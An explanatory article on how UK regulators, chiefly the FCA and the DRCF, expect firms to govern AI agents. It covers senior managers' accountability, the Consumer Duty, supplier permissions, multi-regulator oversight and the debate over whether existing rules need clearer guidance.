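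Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that under the FCA's statement of 24 November 2026, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether they build it or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. For example, if credit applications to a retailer tripled before Christmas and it hired no extra reviewers, each review would have to take less than seven minutes instead of 20. A senior manager should have a plan for that, such as letting applicants wait longer.

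The FCA also referred to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) explains that firms already have to monitor how customers fare and put problems right. If a lender's figures showed that its agent was wrongly recommending refusal for many people with irregular incomes, and the lender did nothing, it would struggle to argue that similar refusals later were unforeseeable.

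Suppliers may also need permission from the FCA. Albu reports that a company cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider if its agent carries out regulated activities, such as arranging credit. An agent that at first only explains loans could later arrange them, so the supplier would need to check again whether it needs permission each time it adds a feature.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents to contact them. They need to know how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. These agents might make refunds so easy to claim that the retailer receives 20,000 requests a month instead of 10,000, which would change many of the calculations above.

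### What the digital regulators tell firms in general

Most organisations are not subject to a senior managers regime. According to the DRCF's March 2026 paper, an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law, whatever its industry. The paper also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. It is meant to encourage discussion and does not set policy, but the duties it describes come from existing law.

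Its example of a retailer's assistant shows how small additions to an agent can involve more regulators. The assistant handles customers' data, so it concerns the ICO from the start. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the FCA may become involved. If it searches other shops' websites for a substitute item, Ofcom, the communications regulator, might treat it as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The Competition and Markets Authority could take an interest if the assistant affected whether customers received refunds or steered them away from rivals' offers. The retailer should therefore review its controls whenever the agent gets a new tool, even if the model stays the same.

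The DRCF adds that when several agents work together, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, so it suggests mapping the system. For the retailer, this could be a single page listing each agent, what it can open, which agents it passes work to and who owns it.

### Whether existing rules are clear enough

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), led the FCA to promise more guidance. The MPs had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). They also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by then.

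All three authorities rejected the criticism in April, saying that existing frameworks already applied and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The FCA pointed to its rules on conduct, governance, internal controls and consumer protection. The Bank mentioned its 2023 principles for managing model risk, which it planned to develop further. Its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

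The authorities have since done much of what the MPs wanted. The Treasury has designated four technology companies, and the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October.

Firms disagree about how much explanation the existing rules need, but some in the industry see no need for new ones. Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, argues in CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services* that good governance can deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation.

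TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the organisation's members wanted non-binding examples of how the rules apply to particular situations, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the government's website, supports technology-neutral rules but acknowledges that regulators' help needs to be more accessible, consistent and practical.

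The regulators are right that the rules apply to agents, but firms can still struggle to work out what the rules require. A senior manager knows she must take reasonable steps, but she cannot tell from the regime whether it is enough for a colleague to decide 50 applications again each month. In *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts*, HCR Law asks whether she can rely on a general grasp of a tool or needs to understand its more complex features. The FCA's October examples have not ended the complaints. A month later, in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

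The FCA is keeping the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged after the Mills Review, although A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects it to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, full autonomy seems unlikely to fit the current framework well. That matters little for an agent that recommends loans to a person, but much more for one that would lend without anyone's involvement.

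The critics have the stronger case on practical guidance, but a fixed number of checks would be a poor solution. Fifty repeat decisions a month may be enough for a lender with 1,000 applications but far too few for one that has just changed its model. Worked examples that explain how a firm chose its number would be more useful. The FCA could develop some in the Agentic Policy Sprint it is planning with firms, technology providers and policymakers. A lender that has already recorded its assumptions and test results will be able to compare them with those examples, and will have some evidence of reasonable steps if the FCA asks before the examples are available.
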